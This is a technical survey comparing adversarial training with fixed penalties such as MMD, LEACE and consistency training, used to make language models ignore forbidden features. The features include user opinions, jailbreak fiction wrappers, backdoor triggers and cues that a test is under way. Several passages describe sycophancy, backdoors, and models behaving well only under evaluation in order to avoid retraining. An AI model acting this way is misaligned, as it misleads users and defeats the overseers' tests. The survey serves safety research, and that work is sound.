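# Adversarial training and fixed penalties for making AI models ignore forbidden features and triggers

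## Two ways to train a model to ignore something

Training for invariance means training a machine-learning model to behave the same way whether or not its input has a particular feature. Safety researchers use it on language models, which often react to features that should make no difference. There are two broad methods. One trains the model against an *adversary*, a second optimiser that searches throughout training for any remaining dependence on the feature. The other adds a *fixed penalty*, a term whose form the researchers choose in advance, to the quantity that training minimises, and uses no adversary.

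Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the problem in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. A model correctly answers a four-choice science question with (D), helium. When the prompt also contains "I believe the answer is (B)", the model answers (B), hydrogen. When the researchers instead remove the opinion and swap the two labels, so that helium becomes (B), the model correctly answers (B). A model that always chose the same letter would be useless, so the model should still respond to changes in the options while ignoring the user's opinion.

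That opinion is a *forbidden feature*, a property of the input that should not influence the model's behaviour. If the model is grading essays, the writer's gender is another. The sentence that conveys the opinion is a *cue*, text that points towards an answer or a behaviour without giving valid evidence for it. A *trigger* is an input pattern that switches on a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor.

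There are safety reasons to train models to ignore each of these. Models that agree with whatever the user believes (*sycophancy*) repeat the user's mistakes back to them. Wang and colleagues (2025) tested seven model families and found that a bare "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). Similarly, in a jailbreak, a model that refuses a direct request for help with a bomb complies when the user wraps the request in realistic fiction. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's opinion and the fictional wrapper as one problem, since in both cases the model already responds well to the plain prompt.

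Backdoors are harder because the defender usually does not know the trigger, which can be any input pattern. Signs of being tested are even harder to identify. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, represents the problem as a policy $\pi(a \mid x, r)$, where the model chooses action $a$ given the input $x$ and a hidden variable $r$ that indicates whether this is an evaluation or real use. The evaluator sees only $x$ and $a$, so a model that behaves well everywhere and one that behaves well only under test can produce identical records. It is less clear how much current models do this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which changing a model's test awareness shifted its safety-relevant behaviour, though the size and direction of the shift varied between models, and other studies that found smaller effects.

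Total invariance may also be the wrong target. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) point out in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* that cues are sometimes right. A model that ignores every cue loses the good ones too. *Selectivity* means ignoring a feature when it misleads while still using it when it is informative.

### Basic vocabulary

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, $\theta$. The *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly adjusting $\theta$ in small steps against the *gradient*, the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

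Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can teach the model to copy example responses (supervised fine-tuning), to favour the better of two responses (preference training), or to raise the score its own responses receive (reinforcement learning). Most of the methods discussed here are used during fine-tuning, though the habits they target can already be present in the base model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that every base model it tested showed deference to a claim in the prompt.

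*Activations* are the numbers a model computes between its input and output. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, each token position has its own list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the helium example, Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion enters the residual stream of the prompt's last token around layer 12 of 32, and the answer appears at layer 17. They found this by *patching*, which means running the model on one prompt while overwriting some activations with those from another prompt, and checking whether the answer changes.

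A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what information the activations contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to studies that tried to predict properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a single layer's activations.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution $p$ is from another, $q$:

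$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree on every outcome $y$, and swapping them generally changes its value. Fine-tuning recipes often penalise the KL divergence between the new model and the original to stop the model from drifting, and adversarial methods do this too. This penalty does not measure dependence on a forbidden feature, so adding it to an adversarial method does not turn that method into a fixed-penalty one.

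### Three kinds of invariance

A model has *output invariance* when its outputs stay the same if only the forbidden feature changes. One can test this by comparing its outputs on a prompt with and without the cue, but comparing only the chosen answers can miss a large effect. Yao and colleagues measure the model's lead, which is how much more log-probability it gives its own answer than the suggested one, and the *push*, which is how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer flips only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If the lead is 3 and the push is 2, the answer stays the same even though the probabilities have changed a lot. A model could therefore pass a test that compares only answers because training increased its lead, without reducing the push.

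*Representation invariance* means that the model's internal activations carry no information about the forbidden feature. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018), Moyer, Gao and colleagues state this as statistical independence, $h \perp c$, where $h$ is the activations and $c$ is the feature.

*Counterfactual invariance* means that the model would have given the same output had only the feature been different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define it with $X(c)$, the input that would have existed had the feature taken the value $c$ and everything else stayed fixed. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

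$$f(X(c)) = f(X(c')) \quad \text{for all } c, c'$$

For an added sentence like "I think it is B", this is just output invariance, because anyone can delete the sentence. The requirement is much stronger when the feature is a writer's gender, which may have shaped many small choices in an essay. Nobody has the essay that the same person would have written if their gender were different.

Researchers without the missing text instead check that outputs have the same distribution for each value of the feature. A model can pass this check and still depend on the feature. Suppose half of all essays would pass if written by a man and fail if written by a woman, and the reverse is true for the other half. Men and women would pass at equal rates, but changing the writer's gender would flip every result. Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that counterfactual invariance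 implies conditional independence, but that conditional independence puts no bound on how badly counterfactual invariance fails.

What a model represents can also differ from what its behaviour depends on, in both directions. A model can carry information that it never uses. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves this by constructing a classifier whose activations reveal a variable perfectly but whose output depends only on something else. This happens in trained networks too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In its final layers, a probe on the patches containing objects could read the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching those activations did not change the answer. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from a language model's activations one at a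 time. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's predictions relied on it.

The reverse gap, where a probe misses information the model uses, is more worrying for safety. In the middle layers of the counting model, probes recovered the count poorly from the same patches, yet patching those patches still flipped the answer. A failed probe shows only that this type of probe, trained this way, found nothing. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that a classifier fell to chance during training, but a new one trained afterwards on the same activations still recovered the attribute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the better test of removing or changing the information and observing the effect downstream.

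A developer therefore has to choose which kind of invariance to train for. On signs of testing, the blog post *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* argues that a very capable model will probably always be able to recognise a test, so it is better to train for behavioural invariance, where the model doesn't act on that knowledge. One commenter replied that a model with misaligned goals has a motive to act on it, since a bad test result could lead to retraining, so developers would have to solve most of alignment before they could achieve this invariance. This is a serious reason to doubt that the training would work on such a model, but it doesn't show that hiding the test would work better. The commenter expected both approaches to fail on a sufficiently intelligent system.

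### The two objectives

With a fixed penalty, training solves

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D(\theta)$$

With an adversary, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\phi \in \Phi} V(\theta, \phi)$$

In both objectives, $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the task, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily training penalizes dependence on the forbidden feature. The model trains as usual when $\lambda$ is zero, but at very large values training reduces the dependence even if accuracy falls. $D(\theta)$ is a measure of dependence chosen before training. In the adversarial version, $\phi$ is what the adversary controls, $\Phi$ is the set of its possible moves, and $V(\theta,\phi)$ is the amount of dependence that a move exposes. The inner maximum is the most dependence the adversary can expose in the current model.

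A fixed measure detects only the kind of dependence it was built to detect, so a model can satisfy it while depending on the feature in some other way. An adversary can adapt when the form of dependence changes. The drawback is that nobody solves the inner maximum exactly. Training usually alternates between a few steps for the adversary and one for the model, so the model trains against the worst case that a short search could find, and its objective changes from one step to the next. The two families also overlap, because for some choices of $D$ and $V$ their objectives are the same.

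### What the adversary controls

**A classifier that reads activations.** This adversary cannot change anything the model does. It looks at the activations and guesses the forbidden feature, and the model learns to make the guess fail. The standard recipe comes from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, who wanted a classifier trained on one kind of data, such as film reviews, to work on another, such as book reviews. Their network has a feature extractor with parameters $\theta_f$, a part that predicts the label (with loss $L_y$) and a part that predicts which kind of data the input came from (with loss $L_d$). With step size $\mu$, the extractor's update is

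$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Because of the second minus sign, the extractor is updated to raise $L_d$, while the domain classifier lowers it as usual. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a layer that passes activations forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back, hence the name *gradient reversal*. The method aims to make the representation invariant to the forbidden feature, and it needs training data labeled for that feature. Santos-Grueiro applies it to cues that distinguish evaluation from deployment.

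**A perturbation of the activations.** In *latent adversarial training* the adversary reaches inside the model and pushes its activations around, and the model has to behave well anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a lower part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt $x$ into activations, and an upper part $g_\theta$, which turns activations into outputs. The model minimises the loss on a good response $y$ under the perturbation $\delta$:

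$$\min_\theta \; L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)$$

In the older, untargeted version, the adversary picks $\delta$ to maximise this same loss. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which the adversary minimises the loss on a specific bad response $\tilde{y}$, so it and the model no longer optimise the same loss. A cap on the size of $\delta$ keeps the adversary from simply wrecking the computation, and the adversary can change activations only at prompt positions. The method appeals as a defence against backdoors because an unknown trigger must act through the activations, so searching them might reproduce its effect without anyone finding the trigger text.

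**A model that writes prompts.** Here the adversary has only the means that a real user has. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train an attacker $\pi_A$ and a defender $\pi_D$ against each other, an arrangement called *self-play*:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A, y_D)\big]$$

A single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender answers with $y_D$, and a reward model $r$ scores the exchange for safety. The attacker also rewrites harmless requests to look harmful, and gains if the defender refuses them. Otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything.

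### What the penalty matches

**Distributions.** Veitch and colleagues penalise the difference between the model's outputs on inputs with the feature and its outputs on inputs without it:

$$D = \mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid c = 0),\; P(f(X) \mid c = 1)\big)$$

MMD, the *maximum mean discrepancy*, is a distance between two distributions. The penalty needs a label for the feature on each example but no matched pairs. The hard part is choosing which groups to compare, which depends on what causes what in the data. If a model predicts a film's star rating from a review, and the horror films in the data are better than the comedies, even a perfect model's outputs will differ by genre. The penalty should then compare genres only among reviews with the same rating. In other cases, such as predicting from a product review's text how many readers will vote it helpful, it can be right to compare all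 the reviews in each group. The wrong choice may discard useful information or fail to make the model ignore the feature.

**Paired outputs.** When the forbidden feature is a piece of text that can be added or deleted, matched pairs of prompts are easy to make. *Consistency training* uses them to train a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it responds to the same prompt without it. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give the general form as an expected distance between the model's behaviour under two views of one input. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the wrapped prompt, which adds the cue, the user says they think it is 14 and asks whether that is right. *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), introduced by Chua and colleagues, records the model's answer to the clean prompt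 and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. On average, this minimises, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the original model's distribution on the clean prompt to the new model's distribution on the wrapped prompt. Nobody has to write a correct answer, but the method copies whatever the model did on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only jailbreak examples where the model had refused the clean request.

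**Paired activations.** *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, moves the same comparison inside the model:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the residual stream at token position $t$ and layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the frozen parameters from before this training. The average runs only over the tokens that both prompts share at their end, because matching every position made training go wrong. This leaves few tokens to match when a jailbreak adds its text at the end of the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two variants. One matches the hidden states inside each layer's feed-forward block, and the other matches attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others.

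## When an adversary and a penalty are the same objective

The fixed-penalty objective contains a measure of dependence, $D(\theta)$. The adversarial objective replaces $D(\theta)$ with a maximum over the adversary's moves. If a formula gives that maximum, developers can use the formula as a fixed penalty instead of training an adversary.

### A classifier with no restrictions

In gradient reversal, the adversary reads the activations $h$ and gives a probability $r(c \mid h)$ to each value of the forbidden feature $c$. It trains on the cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log r(c \mid h)$, which splits into two parts:

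$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log r(c \mid h)\big] = H(c \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(c \mid h)\,\|\,r(c \mid h)\big)\Big]$$

$H(c \mid h)$ is the *conditional entropy*, the uncertainty about the feature that remains once the activations are known. It does not depend on the classifier. The KL term is zero when the classifier's probabilities match the true ones, so the lowest possible loss is $H(c \mid h)$.

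Now let $V$ be the feature's overall entropy, $H(c)$, minus the classifier's loss. $H(c)$ depends only on the data, so including it leaves the model's gradient unchanged. The adversary's maximum is then

$$\max_r V = H(c) - H(c \mid h) = I(h; c)$$

This is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the activations reveal about the feature when logarithms are taken to base 2. It is zero exactly when the activations and the feature are independent, a condition called representation invariance. Training against an unrestricted, fully optimised classifier is therefore the same as training with $I(h;c)$ as a fixed penalty.

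When the feature has two equally common values, the mutual information has another name. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of activations in the two groups and $M$ their average. Then

$$I(h;c) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M)$$

which is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the groups. It is 0 when the groups have identical activations and 1 bit when they never overlap.

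All of this requires the classifier to reach its optimum. Otherwise, the KL term stays positive and the objective underestimates the information. Suppose the activations perfectly reveal a balanced two-valued feature, so the true information is 1 bit. A half-trained classifier that always gives the right value a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.51 bits, so the objective is only 0.49 bits. A low objective may mean only that the classifier is poor, and Moyer and colleagues point out that the adversarial loss therefore gives no upper bound on the information.

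They propose a penalty that errs in the safer direction. It applies to models whose activations include some random noise, and it uses a decoder $d(x \mid h, c)$ that reconstructs the input from the activations and the feature:

$$I(h;c) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(h \mid x)\,\|\,p(h))\big] - H(x \mid c) - \mathbb{E}\big[\log d(x \mid h, c)\big]$$

The KL term penalizes any variation of the activations with the input. The decoder term reduces that penalty for information that helps reconstruct the input. Since the decoder already receives $c$, storing $c$ in the activations increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction. The decoder is a second network, but it is trained to lower the same loss as the model, so the two don't compete. A poor decoder makes the bound too high, whereas a poor adversary makes its estimate too low.

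### A critic confined to a kernel space

The adversary can also be a *critic*, a function $f$ that assigns a number to each activation. Its score is the difference between its averages over the two groups. $f$ must be limited in some way, because otherwise multiplying it by ten would multiply the score by ten.

A *kernel* supplies the limit. This is a function $k(h,h')$ that measures how similar two activations are. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma$. Each kernel defines a space of functions, built from weighted sums of its similarity curves, in which every function has a size, or norm. If the critic's norm can be at most 1, its best score is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

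$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0, P_1) = \max_{\|f\| \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_0} f(h) - \mathbb{E}_{P_1} f(h)$$

This still looks like a search. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test for Functional Data* (2020) explains that the *reproducing property* of the kernel space removes it. The property is that evaluating $f$ at a point is the same as taking an inner product, $f(h) = \langle f, k(h,\cdot)\rangle$. Averaging over a group gives $\mathbb{E}_{P_0} f = \langle f, \mu_0 \rangle$, where $\mu_0$ is the group's average similarity curve. The critic's score is therefore $\langle f, \mu_0 - \mu_1\rangle$. An inner product with a function of norm 1 is largest when that function points in the same direction, so the best critic is $\mu_0 - \mu_1$ scaled to norm 1, and its score is $\|\mu_0 - \mu_1\|$. Squaring and expanding gives

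$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(h_0, h_0') + \mathbb{E}\,k(h_1, h_1') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(h_0, h_1)$$

where $h_0, h_0'$ are independent draws from one group and $h_1, h_1'$ from the other. This is the average similarity within each group minus twice the average similarity across groups. Anyone can estimate it from a batch of activations without training a critic.

Researchers have used this in image generation. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2015) replaced the discriminator with MMD, under the heading "MMD as an adversary". *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) made the same substitution to avoid what it calls the "hard minimax objective".

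The same reasoning applies to invariance. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, describe an adversary as "essentially a parametric distributional distance". They also point out that using a fixed distance to compare every pair of feature values takes 45 distances for a feature with ten values, and that the number grows with the square of the number of values. They instead mix examples from all the groups into two batches, in proportions that change at each step, and penalise the single distance between the batches.

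### Linear classifiers

With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, MMD is the distance between the two groups' mean activations. Belrose and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that if these means are equal, no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy or squared error, and that some linear predictor does better if they differ.

Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average. Replacing every activation with its group's mean can therefore never raise a linear predictor's loss. If the means are equal, this replacement makes every example identical, so no predictor can then do better than a constant guess. The other half shows that a constant guess can minimise cross-entropy only if the means are equal, because otherwise a small weight on the direction in which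 they differ would lower the loss.

This gives an exact way to defeat every linear adversary at once. Let $s$ be the covariance between the activations and a two-valued feature, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, and $\mu$ their mean. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, the LEACE edit is

$$h \;\mapsto\; h - s\,\frac{s^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{s^\top \Sigma^{-1} s}$$

The edit removes one direction from the activations. Among all edits that equalise the group means using a linear map and a constant shift, it changes the activations least on average.

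In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) set up a game in which a projection deletes directions from the activations and a linear predictor is trained to recover the feature from what is left. When the predictor is a linear regression, they found an exact solution, which deletes the covariance between the activations and the feature. With the logistic loss used for classification, the game is not convex, as *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) notes, so they relaxed the problem and solved it by gradient steps. LEACE, a later method, gives the answer for all convex losses in one formula.

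### What a linear measure misses

Suppose that two groups' activations are normally distributed with mean 0, but the variance is 1 for one group and 4 for the other. The means are equal, so a penalty on their difference is zero, and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. A linear adversary trained on cross-entropy learns to give each group a probability of 50% for every example, so the model is already invariant by both measures.

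A classifier can tell the groups apart by the size of the activation. The two densities are equal where $x^2 = \tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2$, or $x = \pm 1.36$. The best rule is to guess the narrow group between these points and the wide group outside them. This rule is right for 83% of the narrow group and 50% of the wide group, or about 66% overall when the groups are equally common.

Even a linear rule with a single cutoff at 1.36 would be right 58% of the time. Cross-entropy training moves away from this rule because any nonzero weight raises the loss when the means are equal. A linear adversary can therefore fail to detect dependence even when a linear rule with a well-chosen cutoff would beat chance.

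MMD with a Gaussian kernel does detect the difference, and *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) notes that its averages have exact formulas when the distributions are normal. For independent draws from $N(0,a)$ and $N(0,b)$, the average similarity is $1/\sqrt{1+(a+b)/\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma = 1$ this gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{9}} - \frac{2}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.094$$

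The Gaussian kernel is *characteristic*, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. But the size of the MMD for a given difference depends on the kernel's width. For the same two groups, the squared MMD is 0.017 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.0006 with $\sigma = 10$, which would be hard to distinguish from sampling noise in a training batch.

### Perturbations

An adversary that perturbs activations, as in latent adversarial training, also reduces to a formula if the part of the model above the perturbation is linear. Take a classifier that computes $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts the label $y = +1$ or $-1$ from the sign. Its *margin* on an example is $y(w \cdot h + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. If the adversary may add any $\delta$ with norm at most $\epsilon$, its best move is to push directly against the weights, $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\,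 w/\|w\|$, and

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\big(w \cdot (h + \delta) + b\big) = y(w \cdot h + b) - \epsilon\,\|w\|$$

For example, $w = (3, 4)$ has norm 5, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the worst perturbation reduces the margin by 0.5. For a positive example this perturbation is $(-0.06, -0.08)$, and its dot product with $w$ is $-0.18 - 0.32 = -0.5$. Training against the adversary is the same as subtracting $\epsilon\|w\|$ from every margin before computing the loss, so there is no need to search for perturbations.

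Under this formula, the adversary penalises weight equally in all directions, so it doesn't target any particular feature. If the forbidden feature corresponds to a known direction $u$ of length 1, and the adversary can move activations only along $u$, the loss of margin becomes $\epsilon\,|w \cdot u|$, which penalises only the model's use of that direction. In the example, with $u = (1, 0)$, the loss of margin is 0.3.

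In a deep network, the effect of a perturbation depends on where the activations already are, so no such formula exists. One can approximate the network by a straight line at each point, which replaces $w$ with the gradient and yields a fixed penalty on the gradient's size. The alternative is to keep the search and put it inside a penalty. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, do this for image classifiers with a method called TRADES. With $\lambda$ as the penalty's weight (the inverse of the symbol in their paper), the objective is

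$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

The penalty compares the model's output on an image with its output on a slightly altered copy, $x'$. For each batch, training starts with $x'$ equal to the image plus a tiny random shift, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the image itself. It then changes $x'$ over several steps to increase the difference between the outputs, keeping $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the image, and updates the model on the result. Consistency training has the same form, with a wrapped prompt in place of $x'$, but researchers usually choose the wrapped prompts beforehand.

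The choice of comparison point matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using an attack that takes 20 gradient steps on each image.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with randomly altered copies | 94.64% | 0.15% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 95.34% | 0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% |
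| TRADES, $\lambda = 6$ | 84.92% | 56.61% |

They ran the two fixed penalties themselves and may not have tuned them as well as their own method, but tuning is unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points. Lengthening the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.43%. Gaining this robustness lowered accuracy on ordinary images. In a separate series with a smaller network, increasing $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 27% to 51% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 91% to 82%.

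### The price of complete invariance

If the forbidden feature is correlated with the correct label, removing all information about the feature also removes information about the label, however the model is trained. Suppose 10% of one group and 90% of the other have a positive label. If the activations carry no information about the group, the model must predict positive at the same rate $p$ in both groups. The error rate is then at least $|0.1 - p|$ in one group and $|0.9 - p|$ in the other, and these add up to at least 0.8. If the groups are equally large, the model is wrong at least 40% of the time.

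A more general bound, which also covers activations that match imperfectly, comes from Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Let $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ be the error rates in the two groups, and let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Whenever the groups' labels differ at least as much as their activations by this measure,

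$$\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_0, Y_1) - d_{JS}(h_0, h_1)\Big)^2$$

Here $Y_0$ and $Y_1$ are the distributions of labels in the two groups, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the distributions of activations. The bound is loose. In the 10% and 90% example, it guarantees only that the combined error is at least 0.27.

The loss of information has an exact value, which Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive for two-valued labels and features that the input fully determines:

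$$\max_{I(h;c) = 0} I(h; Y) = H(Y) - \Delta \cdot H(c)$$

$\Delta$ is the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels. In the example with equal groups, $\Delta = 0.8$ and both entropies are 1 bit, so at most 0.2 bits of the label's 1 bit can be kept. A simple scheme reaches this limit by revealing a positive label for 10% of the examples in each group, a negative label for another 10%, and nothing for the remaining 80%. Those remaining examples are all negative in one group and all positive in the other, so any hint about the label would also reveal the group.

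This matters for sycophancy. If users are usually right, activations that encode the correct answer necessarily carry information about the user's opinion, so requiring representation invariance would damage the model's knowledge of the answer. Output invariance avoids this problem because it only requires the answer to stay the same when the opinion changes and the question doesn't.

Equal label rates don't make matching safe either. The 2019 paper gives an example in which the inputs in one group are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the other between 1 and 2. The correct label is positive between −1/2 and 3/2, so a simple rule makes no mistakes, and half of each group is positive. Adding 1 to every input in the first group and subtracting 1 from every input in the second spreads both groups evenly between 0 and 1. No adversary could then separate them, and every distance between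 their distributions is zero. But the positive half of each group lies on top of the negative half of the other, so any classifier is wrong about each point in exactly one of the groups, and the two error rates add up to 1. Training on the labels of only one group would not reveal this problem.

Some lost accuracy comes from poor training rather than from these limits. Chevalley and colleagues trained a small network with their penalty on artificial data. At the strongest setting, a linear classifier on the network's activations predicted the forbidden feature only at chance, but it predicted the label with just 54.2% accuracy. They attributed the low label accuracy to a correlation between label and feature. But in their equations the two are independent coin flips, and one of the three inputs is the label plus random noise. That input carries no information about the feature and would have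 allowed about 69% accuracy on its own.

### Which independence to ask for

If the goal is counterfactual invariance, complete independence from the feature can be the wrong requirement. Veitch and colleagues use the causal structure of the data to decide whether to compare all examples or only those with the same label. A counterfactually invariant model can use only the part of the text that the feature does not affect, so the right requirement depends on whether that part is correlated with the feature in the training data.

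In the earlier film review example, horror films had better ratings, and the rating causes the text. The usable part of the text is therefore correlated with genre through the rating. That correlation disappears among reviews with the same rating, so the right requirement is conditional independence, $f(X) \perp c \mid Y$.

When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose sentiment is the forbidden feature, and that book reviewers are more cheerful than other reviewers and book buyers more generous with votes. Sentiment and votes are then correlated, but the usable part of the text is still independent of sentiment, so the right requirement is marginal independence, $f(X) \perp c$. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would create a spurious correlation between the usable part and sentiment, because a badly written review with many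 votes probably got them by being about a book, and so is probably cheerful.

The right requirement also depends on where the correlation comes from. Veitch and colleagues show that the conditional requirement is right even when the text causes the label, if the correlation comes from how someone selected the data and the feature has no real bearing on the label.

They tested this by fine-tuning a language model on Amazon clothing reviews. In one test they marked "the" and "a" with meaningless characters that correlated with the rating, then switched the marks. Here the rating causes the text, and the conditional penalty cut the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%. The marginal penalty's best result was 2.8%, and strong settings of it reduced accuracy. In another test the model predicted whether a product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives. The marginal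 penalty was the wrong one for this task, and it made the model more sensitive to the swaps.

Veitch and colleagues used MMD only for concreteness and note that an adversarial method could enforce either requirement. If a classifier adversary receives the label $y$ along with the activations, the derivation above holds with $y$ fixed, and the optimum becomes $I(h; c \mid y)$.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when label and feature are correlated, activations cannot satisfy both the marginal and the conditional versions of LEACE's condition and still support a useful linear prediction of the label. Its example uses 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the forbidden feature is a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

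LEACE makes the average score the same for patients with and without tubes. Suppose that within each group, sick patients score 1 point higher than healthy ones. To equalise the averages, every patient with a tube must then score 0.77 points lower than a patient with the same diagnosis and no tube. A sick patient with a tube therefore scores only 0.23 points above a healthy patient without one. The gap between a sick patient without a tube and a healthy patient with one grows to 1.77 points, but such pairs are far rarer. The tube also remains detectable because it now lowers the score within each diagnosis. An alternative from He and colleagues equalises the means separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE, and it kept leakage within each diagnosis close to LEACE's level.

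### What still differs

An MMD penalty adapts as the model changes, because the formula recomputes the best critic from every batch. But the kernel stays fixed, and it determines which kinds of difference count heavily. The model can therefore lower the penalty without becoming more invariant. In the variance example with $\sigma = 1$, suppose the model divides its activations by ten and a later layer multiplies them by ten again. The model's outputs do not change, and the best classifier is still right 66% of the time, but the squared MMD drops from 0.094 to 0.0006. A classifier adversary could undo the rescaling by enlarging its own weights. With an MMD penalty, researchers who anticipate this particular problem can prevent it by normalising the activations or adjusting the kernel width.

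Training the kernel would remove the need to anticipate every way a model could evade the penalty, but it would also bring back the adversary. In image generation, generators trained with a fixed kernel had fallen short of ordinary GANs on large benchmarks. *MMD GAN* (2017) replaced the Gaussian kernel with one trained adversarially and got significantly better results.

Some other methods adapt less than MMD does. LEACE is exact for the activations used to compute it, but further training shifts the covariance, so the edit has to be recomputed. Consistency training on a prepared list of prompts keeps testing the same cues even as the model changes. TRADES and classifier adversaries search again at every step, but training may never converge because the opponent keeps changing.

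## Why adversarial training can oscillate and penalties can stall

With a fixed penalty, training minimizes a single total loss. If the gradients are exact and the steps small enough, every step lowers that loss, so training can't cycle, although it can stall at a poor solution. Adversarial training has no such guarantee, because the adversary's steps raise the same quantity that the model's steps lower.

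### The xy game

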